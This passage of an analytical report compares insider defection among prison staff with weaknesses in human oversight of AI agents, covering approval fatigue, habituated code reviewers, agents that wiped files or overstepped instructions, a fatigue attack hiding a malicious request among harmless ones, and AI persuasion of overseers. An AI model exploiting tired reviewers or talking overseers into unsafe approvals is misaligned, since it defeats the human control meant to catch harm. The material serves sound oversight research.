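Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. According to Bunn and Sagan, he called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them reported his remarks. In 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. His co-workers may have thought he was joking, and most people who make such remarks probably are.

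Because defection is so rare, staying silent often seems sensible. Someone who notices something odd about a colleague is probably looking at an innocent person, and a report could needlessly damage a friend's career. Even if the suspicion is right, the institution gets most of the benefit, while the person who reported it may suffer retaliation. Shaw and Sellers list fear for the other person's career and fear of retribution among the reasons people don't report. They add that staff sometimes think managers favour the person who worries them.

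Prison officers have an extra reason to keep quiet, because they depend on one another for protection. In Frow-Jones's survey, prison staff were more willing to report conduct they considered more serious, so they are least likely to report the small favours a compromised officer often starts with. By the time colleagues consider the conduct serious, a prisoner may already have leverage over the officer. The survey used invented situations, and some who said they would report a colleague might not do so in practice.

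Fear of discipline was another barrier to reporting in Frow-Jones's research. An officer who has broken small rules may worry that reporting a colleague will lead investigators to those breaches. If everyone on a wing has brought in a newspaper at some point, each has something to lose by reporting the colleague who brings in a phone.

The barriers seem to extend beyond corruption. Civil Service World's *New HMPPS bullying complaints unit to end 'toxic culture', prisons minister says* describes Jennifer Rademaker's review of how the prison and probation service in England and Wales handles complaints of bullying, harassment and discrimination. She found that staff feared retaliation, that many complaints went unreported or were dealt with informally, and that the service had no central record of them. Without such a record, a manager who receives a complaint may not know that others have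 made the same one.

### Why managers look away

Managers often know that something is wrong. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 97% had already caused concern among supervisors or co-workers. In Jaros and colleagues' study, 39% had. Much of the difference is probably due to the types of crime studied, since saboteurs are often openly angry, while someone who steals secrets has good reason to behave normally. Many saboteurs are also former employees who attack after being dismissed, and their employers had usually noticed a problem before dismissing them.

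Organisations that think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite find it especially hard to take insider threats seriously. Bunn and Sagan point out that leaders of such organisations praise employees' loyalty to keep morale high and may come to believe that betrayal happens only elsewhere. Managers also tend to assume that people they like are trustworthy. In 1984, Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Officials then proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. Two Sikh guards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her that October.

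Gandhi's refusal is harder to judge than the failure to deal with Hasan. The proposal treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, and nearly all of them may have been loyal. But she had received death threats, and the proposal would have changed where the guards were posted without ending their careers. Bunn and Sagan sensibly think that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons alone, though Gandhi's reason was also moral.

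Managers who take a warning sign seriously may still do only enough to make it disappear. Officials at Clinton prison moved David Sweat out of Joyce Mitchell's workshop, so they could no longer see the two together, but the relationship continued through notes.

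## Which safeguards work on human guards

Moving David Sweat out of Joyce Mitchell's workshop could only have worked if the two had needed to be in the same room. Most safeguards similarly work only against some kinds of defection. A metal detector, for example, may stop an officer from smuggling phones for money, but not from taking money to ignore a fight. There is also much less evidence on safeguards than on defections, because an institution can count the smugglers it catches but not those it deters.

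### Vetting and psychological screening

Screening deals with what people bring to the job, such as a hidden purpose, heavy debts or a troubling personality. It can't detect a grievance or an attachment that develops years later. That is a serious limit, since most insiders known to have defected seem to have started out honest.

The US Department of Defense considered giving psychological tests to most or all of its applicants. Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing on that scale would be premature. They also interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment, who all wanted the department to test more applicants, but not every applicant.

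Researchers have linked both introversion and narcissism to insider attacks, but so many loyal people have these traits that a test for either would mostly raise false alarms. Such a test also depends on honest answers, and Baweja and colleagues cite research suggesting that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort theirs. Some websites explain how to falsify the results, and infiltrators have the strongest reason to learn how.

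Some questionnaires include scales that detect suspicious patterns of answers. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives one such questionnaire to every candidate for air traffic control, and may ask those who seem defensive to retake it with a warning to be honest. An interview with a clinician relies less on what applicants choose to reveal, but the version designed for security work takes at least three hours per person, including scoring. Interviewing 10,000 applicants would take nearly 20 clinicians a year.

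Screening can also discourage people from getting help. If officers think they will lose their post over a diagnosis, some will avoid treatment and be left with a problem they can't share, like the embezzlers Cressey studied. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the posts where a betrayal would do the most harm, and reassessing people when colleagues or supervisors raise concerns. This seems sensible, but there is little evidence that it prevents attacks. Organisations very rarely measure misconduct before and after they introduce a test, and those that do seldom publish the results.

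### Searching staff

Searches can catch smugglers whatever their motive. They may also help an honest officer under pressure, because he can tell a prisoner that he would never get a phone past the gate.

The largest recent attempt to search prison staff more thoroughly was part of the £100 million Security Investment Programme, which the government announced for England and Wales in 2019. The programme gave 42 men's prisons "airport-style" gates for searching staff and visitors, with metal-detecting archways, handheld detectors and drug dogs. Seven others got a reduced version.

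The Ministry of Justice published two evaluations that cover the searches. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report* (Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 183 people at 12 prisons, including 31 prisoners, and 530 replies to a staff survey. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* (Ramzan, Harries and colleagues, 2024) combines those findings with prison records and the views of the prison service's intelligence analysts.

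Neither team could measure how much contraband the programme had kept out. The ministry had introduced it in all closed men's prisons without a full pilot, so there were no similar prisons to compare them with. There is also no consistent measure of how much contraband enters prisons. The pandemic cut the number of people coming through the gates, and Ramzan and colleagues think this probably reduced smuggling through the gates more than the programme did.

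Some staff told the interviewers that the searches stopped and deterred smuggling when prisons carried them out consistently, but many prisons didn't. When the prison service asked prisons how often they used the new gate security, some reported using it all the time and others never. The programme had paid for extra staff, but governors could move them to other work and often did when they were short of people. One manager said it would have been inhumane to keep prisoners locked up all the time to staff the gate. That is a good reason to move staff, but a smuggler can still take advantage of an unstaffed gate.

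Even a staffed gate had weaknesses. Metal detectors don't find drugs, and some staff thought that colleagues could predict when the searchers would be few or lenient. The searcher might also be corrupt, like Lowanda Atkinson, who did searches in the property room of her South Carolina prison. The junior support staff who ran the gates sometimes had to search officers who outranked them. One imagined an officer replying, "You're band two, you're not looking through my bag".

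Closing other smuggling routes can make bribes more tempting to staff. The intelligence analysts reported that staff can then earn more from smuggling. If searches raise the risk of detection from 5% to 10% but the bribe more than doubles, the honesty condition implies that an officer who considers only the money and the job will be more tempted than before. So a prison that puts scanners in the prisoners' reception area and nets over the yard also needs to watch its staff more closely.

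Frow-Jones warns that staff can take heavy searching as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, and that it can create divisions. Kerr and colleagues heard that searches at the gates met a backlash at first, but some staff said their morale had improved because they worried less about what colleagues might be bringing in. One said the searches had brought everyone into line, however long they had worked there. Searching everyone, including the governor, is probably less insulting than searching only a few people.

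The government has since expanded the scheme. In the ministerial answer *Prisons*, Richards (2025) said that 54 high-risk prisons had such gates, and by then they also had X-ray baggage scanners.

### Making checks certain

A field experiment in Indonesia gives a better idea of how much difference it makes to check every time. Olken (2007) studied about 600 villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group to be told in advance that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the roads, estimated what each road should have cost and compared the estimate with the village's accounts.

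Making audits certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, from a little under 30%. Because Olken assigned the audits at random, this is much stronger evidence than anything from the Security Investment Programme. But most of the losses continued. One likely reason is that an auditor who finds a problem can't guarantee that anyone will be punished. The audits also led to more project jobs for relatives of the officials in charge, which were harder for an auditor to object to.

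Prison officers could adapt in a similar way. An officer who can no longer smuggle phones through the gate might sell information or agree not to search a cell. A skipped search is also harder to check than a road, because it leaves very little evidence, while an engineer can dig up the road and inspect it.

### Rotating staff

Rotation is meant to disrupt relationships, because favours, attachment and leverage, like the secret bargains in Tirole's model, all depend on the same people continuing to meet. In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea with volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Bonn.

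One volunteer played a firm and another an official, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, which the volunteers later exchanged for real money. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then chose between a fair decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the other 16 people in the session.

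The official always earned more from the fair decision, even after taking a bribe, so it made sense for the firm to offer one only if it expected her to return the favour. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game and have to stop playing.

Abbink had data from an earlier experiment in which 18 pairs played the same game together for all 30 rounds. In the new experiment, 54 volunteers changed partners at random every round.

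| | Same partner throughout | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Staff rotation reduced the average bribe offered by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67%. The smaller bribes explain only part of the drop in corrupt decisions, because officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to return the favour to a stranger. The published version of the study, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reached the same conclusion.

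Later experiments agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but are less clear about whether it deters bribers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. With rotation, just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, volunteers playing officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers. The German firms expected this and offered bribes less often.

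Abbink points out that the experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and the loss of experience. These could be serious on a prison wing. An officer who has known a prisoner for a year may notice that he has stopped eating, or that two men who used to talk now avoid each other. No real prison could give every prisoner a new officer each day, and Sykes found that new guards inherited their predecessors' arrangements with prisoners. A manager could also use rotation to get rid of a suspected smuggler, who would then have new prisoners to sell to.

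Rotation is therefore most attractive in posts where knowing the prisoners matters less, such as searching bags or handling property. If Atkinson's prison had moved her out of the property room after two years, it would have lost some experience there, but she would have been much less useful to the prisoners who paid her.

### Requiring two people to agree

Many institutions require two people to approve a sensitive decision, a rule that anti-corruption specialists call the *four-eyes principle*. In theory, it makes bribery much harder. If 60% of officials would do a corrupt favour and two of them decide independently, both will agree to it only 36% of the time.

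*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the four-eyes principle in Munich and found that corruption increased. In the game, a briber could offer up to 12 units of money, and an official who accepted received three times as much. The official could then keep the money and do nothing, or spend four units to give the briber 16 at a cost of 24 to the public. That cost fell on four other volunteers in some sessions and reduced a donation to a medical charity in others.

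Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they did not agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either member could veto a corrupt decision. In the main comparison, each member of a pair received as much as a lone official would have, so smaller shares could not explain the result.

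Schikora attributes this to pairs being better at working out how to make money. A lone official might take a bribe and do nothing in return, but a pair was more likely to see that returning the favour would bring more bribes in later rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the people who would lose out.

A second person may still be useful despite this result. Schikora's officials shared the proceeds, stayed together for ten rounds and could persuade each other. They could veto a corrupt decision but not report it, and the game included no risk of getting caught. A real second signatory who takes no share of the bribe and can go to an investigator would be much more dangerous to a corrupt colleague.

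The rule has a different effect when it applies to bribers. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people on the briber's side and found no effect when the game was played once, but fewer bribes when it was repeated. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff gives the four-eyes principle as one of six examples of why some standard anti-corruption measures are criticized as costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

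Whether the second person is a check or an accomplice depends largely on what that person stands to gain. At the Russian plant, the head of isotope production recruited eight colleagues, and the extra people made it easier to steal. Someone who gains nothing from the deal has much less reason to go along with it, though they might still do so out of loyalty or fear. The second person also needs to decide before hearing the first person's opinion, and to be able to report a problem to someone outside the pair. A junior officer who has to countersign a superior's decision may not feel free to refuse.

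The way an institution chooses the pairs may be just as important. If one officer in 50 is corrupt and a computer pairs officers at random, only about one pair in 2,500 will consist of two corrupt officers. If officers arrange their own shifts, a corrupt officer can look for a willing partner, and that calculation no longer applies. Random pairing, changed often, combines the four-eyes principle with the benefit of rotation. It won't help if the honest partner trusts the other too much to check, as when Gene Palmer delivered Mitchell's frozen meat without looking inside it.

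### Counter-corruption units

The Security Investment Programme also expanded the prison service's Counter Corruption Unit, which tries to stop staff from becoming corrupt and investigates those who do. The money paid for 58 caseworkers in prisons and 20 police investigators. Such a unit can act when staff have sexual relationships with prisoners or sell information, as well as when they smuggle. Because it is independent of the prison, it can also make reporting easier for officers who don't trust their managers.

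About 65% of the staff who replied to the survey said they understood what counted as corruption better than they had two years earlier, and 82% were confident that the service would take a report seriously. But staff chose whether to reply, and two years of experience would have taught them something anyway. Only 39% had been invited to the unit's training session.

The training may have helped prosecutors more than it changed behaviour. Kerr and colleagues heard that some corrupt staff had previously escaped prison by telling judges that nobody had trained them, and that this excuse no longer worked. But the two officers at Buckley Hall had taken a course and formed relationships with prisoners anyway.

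Confidentiality was a weak point. In the survey, 39% of respondents had little or no confidence that the service would keep their identity secret if they reported a concern. One interviewee described prisoners repeating what colleagues had written in intelligence reports. Security staff said the prisoners had guessed, but the interviewee's colleagues still became less willing to report.

Adding investigators also turned up more cases, sometimes more than they could handle. Staff who submitted a report often heard nothing back and assumed that nobody had acted on it. Some people thought that the attention to corruption made colleagues trust one another less. This supports Frow-Jones's warning better than the evidence on searches does, perhaps because an investigation singles people out, unlike a search at the gate. But a little less trust might be worth it on a wing where officers have been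 protecting a smuggler.

### Pay, fairness and support

Higher pay gives staff more to lose, while fair treatment removes some of the grievances they might use as excuses. The prison service's analysts thought the rising cost of living might make some low-paid staff easier to corrupt, but Ramzan and colleagues had no data to test this.

In 2016, researchers at CERT argued that employers rely too heavily on monitoring and punishment. They recommended adding "positive incentives" that help staff feel absorbed in their work, connected to their colleagues and supported by the organisation. In a small survey of organisations with insider threat programmes, those whose employees felt better supported tended to report less misbehaviour.

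That survey is weak evidence that supporting employees prevents betrayal. Employees who behave well may get better treatment, and a well-run organisation probably has both happier staff and better security. The argument for support is still attractive, because support has other benefits even if it prevents no betrayals. But support offers little protection against people who defect out of conviction or love.

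Two of Frow-Jones's five recommendations to the prison service concern support. Staff need enough experienced colleagues and suitable pay, and managers, whom she calls the "squeezed middle", need more help. She also recommends better vetting with a minimum age of 21, and training that explains why the rules matter. Finally, she wants the service to deal with all types of wrongdoing, so that it notices minor breaches before they become serious.

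The last recommendation is the most persuasive, because the favours that give prisoners leverage usually start small. The case for a higher minimum age is weaker, since the number of young staff who commit offences may only reflect whom prisons hire. It would also make recruitment harder for prisons already short of officers. The recommendations draw on a literature review and research in two prisons, but Frow-Jones didn't test whether any of them reduces wrongdoing.

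### Owning up early

If an officer has brought in a newspaper and now faces a demand for a phone charger, a way to own up with little penalty would help more directly than any of the other safeguards.

The Counter Corruption Unit offers "Prevent Resilience and Support Meetings" for staff who may be vulnerable to corruption. When a prison has intelligence that someone is at risk, a manager from outside the prison can invite them to one. The meeting isn't a punishment, and Kerr and colleagues heard that most staff came to appreciate it after some discomfort. But only 23% of survey respondents knew what these meetings were. The meetings also depend on somebody else noticing a problem, and some staff thought they often came too late.

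The unit's managers also hold "on-side" meetings with staff six weeks to three months after they start, to ask how the job is going and whether any prisoner has tried to manipulate them. This would be an ideal time for an officer to mention a newspaper, before the prisoner asks for anything worse. But senior staff complained that the meetings didn't happen consistently. The officer would also need a promise of light punishment before he took the risk, which a supportive conversation doesn't provide.

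American aviation has made such a promise since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and if they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation authority will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. The system has received more than a million reports, which shows that many people will admit mistakes when they trust the protection. But the protection excludes deliberate violations, and a prison officer who brings in a newspaper usually knows that he is breaking a rule. A prison would have to forgive small defections even when they are deliberate, and it is an open question whether staff would use such a scheme honestly.

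Leniency, another of Lambsdorff's six examples, could go wrong in a prison. If staff can confess as often as they like, the rule against small favours will soon mean nothing, so the promise of leniency should probably cover only a first or second breach. Leniency for prisoners is harder to get right. If a prisoner can report an officer without being punished for his own part, his threats to do so become more credible. But a prisoner whom an officer has coerced into sex also needs to be able to report it safely, and that matters more than protecting an officer from blackmail over a favour as small as a newspaper. A prison could protect prisoners who report abuse and still let officers escape blackmail over minor breaches by confessing first.

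## How routine approval weakens the oversight of AI

A software engineer who lets an AI system delete the wrong files has usually approved the deletion without taking in what it would do, after approving hundreds of harmless requests that looked much the same. Unlike a prison officer who admits to bringing in a newspaper, she didn't knowingly break a rule, so her failure is a lapse rather than a defection. Lapses seem to be by far the most common failure among AI overseers.

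Many of these lapses involve coding agents, which write code, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, many of them ask permission before doing anything that could cause damage. The user can approve the request, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Other kinds of agents also rely heavily on human judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

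### Why approving makes sense

Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read a request carefully, one request in 2,000 would do damage, and the damage would take eight hours to repair. Approving a request unread then adds about 14 seconds of repair work on average, so an engineer saves time on every request by not reading it.

The habit becomes dangerous when a request differs from the others in a way she can't see without reading it. On these figures, reading is worth the time once the damage would take more than about 17 hours to repair. A command that wipes a company's customer records would do far more harm than that, mostly to other people, but it may look like the last fifty commands she approved.

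In a model from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), even a reviewer who judges the risk perfectly checks less as AI improves. Suppose that each minute of checking halves the chance of missing an error. When 8% of an agent's changes contain an error, the reviewer spends four minutes on each change and misses one error in 16, so 0.5% of all changes go through with an error. Then the agent improves, and only 4% of its changes contain an error. The fourth minute is no longer worth her time, so she checks for three and misses one error in eight, and 0.5% of all changes still go through with an error. The improvement has saved her time but hasn't made the code safer. Further improvements have the same effect until errors are so rare that she stops checking altogether.

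The prison guards whom Sykes studied also ignored minor breaches because enforcing every rule would have made their job impossible. But an officer who lets a prisoner linger on the landing has seen the breach and decided to overlook it, while the engineer doesn't know there is one.

Some cases fall between the two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it properly. One student said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good". If a paid reviewer knowingly approved changes this way while the employer believed someone was reading them, it would be much closer to turning a blind eye.

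### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of its requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them.

The later article describes a more informative experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. This decline is an example of *habituation*, in which people check less carefully after many uneventful repetitions of the same check.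 When the cause is weariness with the requests, people in the industry call it *approval fatigue*.

But habituation during the session can't be the main explanation, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it too. Some may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the experiment may exaggerate how careless people normally are.

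Anthropic was also arguing for a product, "auto mode", which replaces most human approvals with an automated reviewer. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

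People also approve questionable actions before they have had much time to get tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse all 18 of its actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since many people might welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% also let the assistant read their bank transactions.

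Another cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed and sometimes code with a hidden defect. The participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in general ways that could not have revealed the defect.

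Some users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command can do almost anything. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

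However, many users still check what agents do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software professionals in which 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 73.9% said they manually reviewed the changes an agent had made. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users in the coding sessions it studied interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of their instructions to it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

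Many people seem to focus on the plan and the finished work, which is a reasonable way to catch mistakes they can undo. It doesn't help with a command that sends a password to a stranger, because the stranger has the password before anyone reviews the result.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Scrutiny may also decline when people review finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review changes that AI agents propose to software projects on GitHub. They used public records covering seven months of 2025 and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes, with 11,429 reviews in total. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, so a difference couldn't arise just because more lenient reviewers had joined.

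The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part to 36.8% in the later part. The difference is larger between the two extremes of experience:

| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers therefore wrote 22% fewer comments and 28% fewer words. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. The correlation between the two changes was −0.556, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the two changes rank reviewers in exactly opposite orders.

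Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so they may have approved more changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, because they think reviewers with justified trust would approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before.

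That argument is weak. In the model from *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer with justified trust does inspect less. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong also has little to comment on, so better code would raise approvals and reduce comments even if everyone read just as carefully. The correlation of −0.556 fits the innocent interpretation about as well as it fits habituation. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code had improved.

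They have some evidence against the innocent interpretation. Approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the date, but if the agents had improved, new reviewers should have approved more of their code too. However, each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so it is hard to separate the two. Reviewers also approved less human-written code in the same projects, 29.1% in June compared with 37.8% in January. They therefore probably hadn't become more lenient about everything, though the AI code may still have improved.

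Scrutiny may well have declined, but the study can't show that it fell too far. Even in their latest reviews, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes. A better test would be to compare how many faults later turned up in code approved early and in code approved late.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Some agents wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. Problems with the user's review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both.

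Zhong and colleagues say that people who turned on automatic approval accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. People can also leave a safeguard off after the reason for turning it off has passed. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Paying attention might not have helped with the 31 uninformative requests. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code. Calling the approval a lapse would be unfair if the person had no practical way to see the danger.

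The 105 reports make up 36% of the collection, but poor review may contribute to a different share of all such accidents. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one, and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that had caused no known harm. The users were only part of the problem, since errors by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports and failures in the software that runs it were a factor in 218.

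### A fixed amount of attention

Even reviewers with plenty of time may disagree about what is too risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers sorted 125 actions by a coding agent into those that were safe, needed approval, or should be blocked by the system. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, about halfway between the level expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). The most pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the most cautious called only 45 safe.

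All three reviewers were AI models playing a role, and Turan had deliberately chosen many hard cases. People judging ordinary actions might agree more often. But if competent people disagree even half as much, an investigator can't assume that everyone who approved a harmful action had stopped paying attention.

Most reviewers have limited time. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes of real attention a day and divides it equally among the requests. One request in 100 is harmful and, as before, each minute of checking halves the chance of missing the harm. The table shows the results over 200 working days, or about a year.

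| Requests per day | Time for each | Share of harmful requests missed | Harmful requests approved in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 13% | 5 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 50% | 60 |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 81% | 325 |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 93% | 1,120 |

When requests increase tenfold, from 20 to 200 a day, harmful approvals increase 65-fold, because there are ten times as many harmful requests and the reviewer misses a much larger share of them. She is working just as hard as before, and her employer can still truthfully say that a person reviews every action.

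She would do better to review fewer requests. Suppose software picks out the 20 it rates riskiest of the 200 and lets the rest go ahead, and those 20 include 90% of the harmful ones. She can then spend three minutes on each, and 85 harmful requests get through in a year instead of 325. She would do as well as before if the 20 included only about 21% of the harmful requests, roughly twice the 10% that a random selection would include.

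Turan reached a similar result by simulating a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent the reviewer 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody had fitted the assumed curve to data from real people.

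An attacker could also deliberately tire a reviewer with many harmless requests and hide a malicious one among them. In the simulation, an attack using 50 harmless requests succeeded 40% of the time against a system that referred nearly everything to the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, and concludes that approving actions one at a time is "already showing strain".

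### Loss of skill and proposed remedies

A rested reviewer with only 20 requests may still be unable to judge them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities it requires. A programmer who stops writing code gets less practice at recognising bad code, and someone who learned the job with an agent may never have learned to recognise it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

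The argument is plausible, but the evidence on AI agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on older research into automation and on people's own accounts. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but this is weak evidence about whether an engineer can still spot a dangerous command.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some would make the reviewer think before approving, such as having her record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Others would save her attention. Software could check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and related actions could be grouped for her to review together. Enforced breaks and rotation would limit fatigue, and regular work without AI would preserve her skills. They also want organisations to choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. That would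 be a big change for coding agents, because the person approving a command is usually the one who wants the task finished.

Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Without planted errors, a manager can't easily tell a reviewer who has had nothing to catch from one who misses everything. Planted errors also give the reviewer a reason to keep reading. If one request in 2,000 is harmful and the employer plants an error in one of every 50, the reviewer has about 40 times as many problems to find. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

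Reducing the number of requests won't necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. Yan had a second group of 35 people set standing rules for the assistant in advance, such as never letting it spend money. For 114 of the 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time. They received about 11 requests on average instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. After adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on everything. The simulated day was too short to show whether fewer requests would help someone who had been approving them for months.

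Careless approvals may also affect future AI systems, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired person may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training could favour agents that make their plans look simple over agents that make the risks easy to see.

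## How AI systems can change an overseer's mind

A reviewer who reads every request carefully can still make the wrong decision if she relies on the AI system's own account of why the request is safe. The system might talk her out of a correct judgement. She might also grow attached to it, or come to believe that it is a person her employer is mistreating. Most of the evidence comes from students, paid volunteers and ordinary users, but in one well-known case a tester took the side of the system he was testing.

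### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with plans published in advance, in which AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 online volunteers. In the first three experiments, each volunteer rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The volunteers weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

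The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
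| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. They think it normally wins by making more factual claims. The claims didn't have to be true, and volunteers who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. An overseer can check claims against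 the code or the logs, but a longer message takes longer to check, and she may have hundreds to get through.

In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little is at stake.

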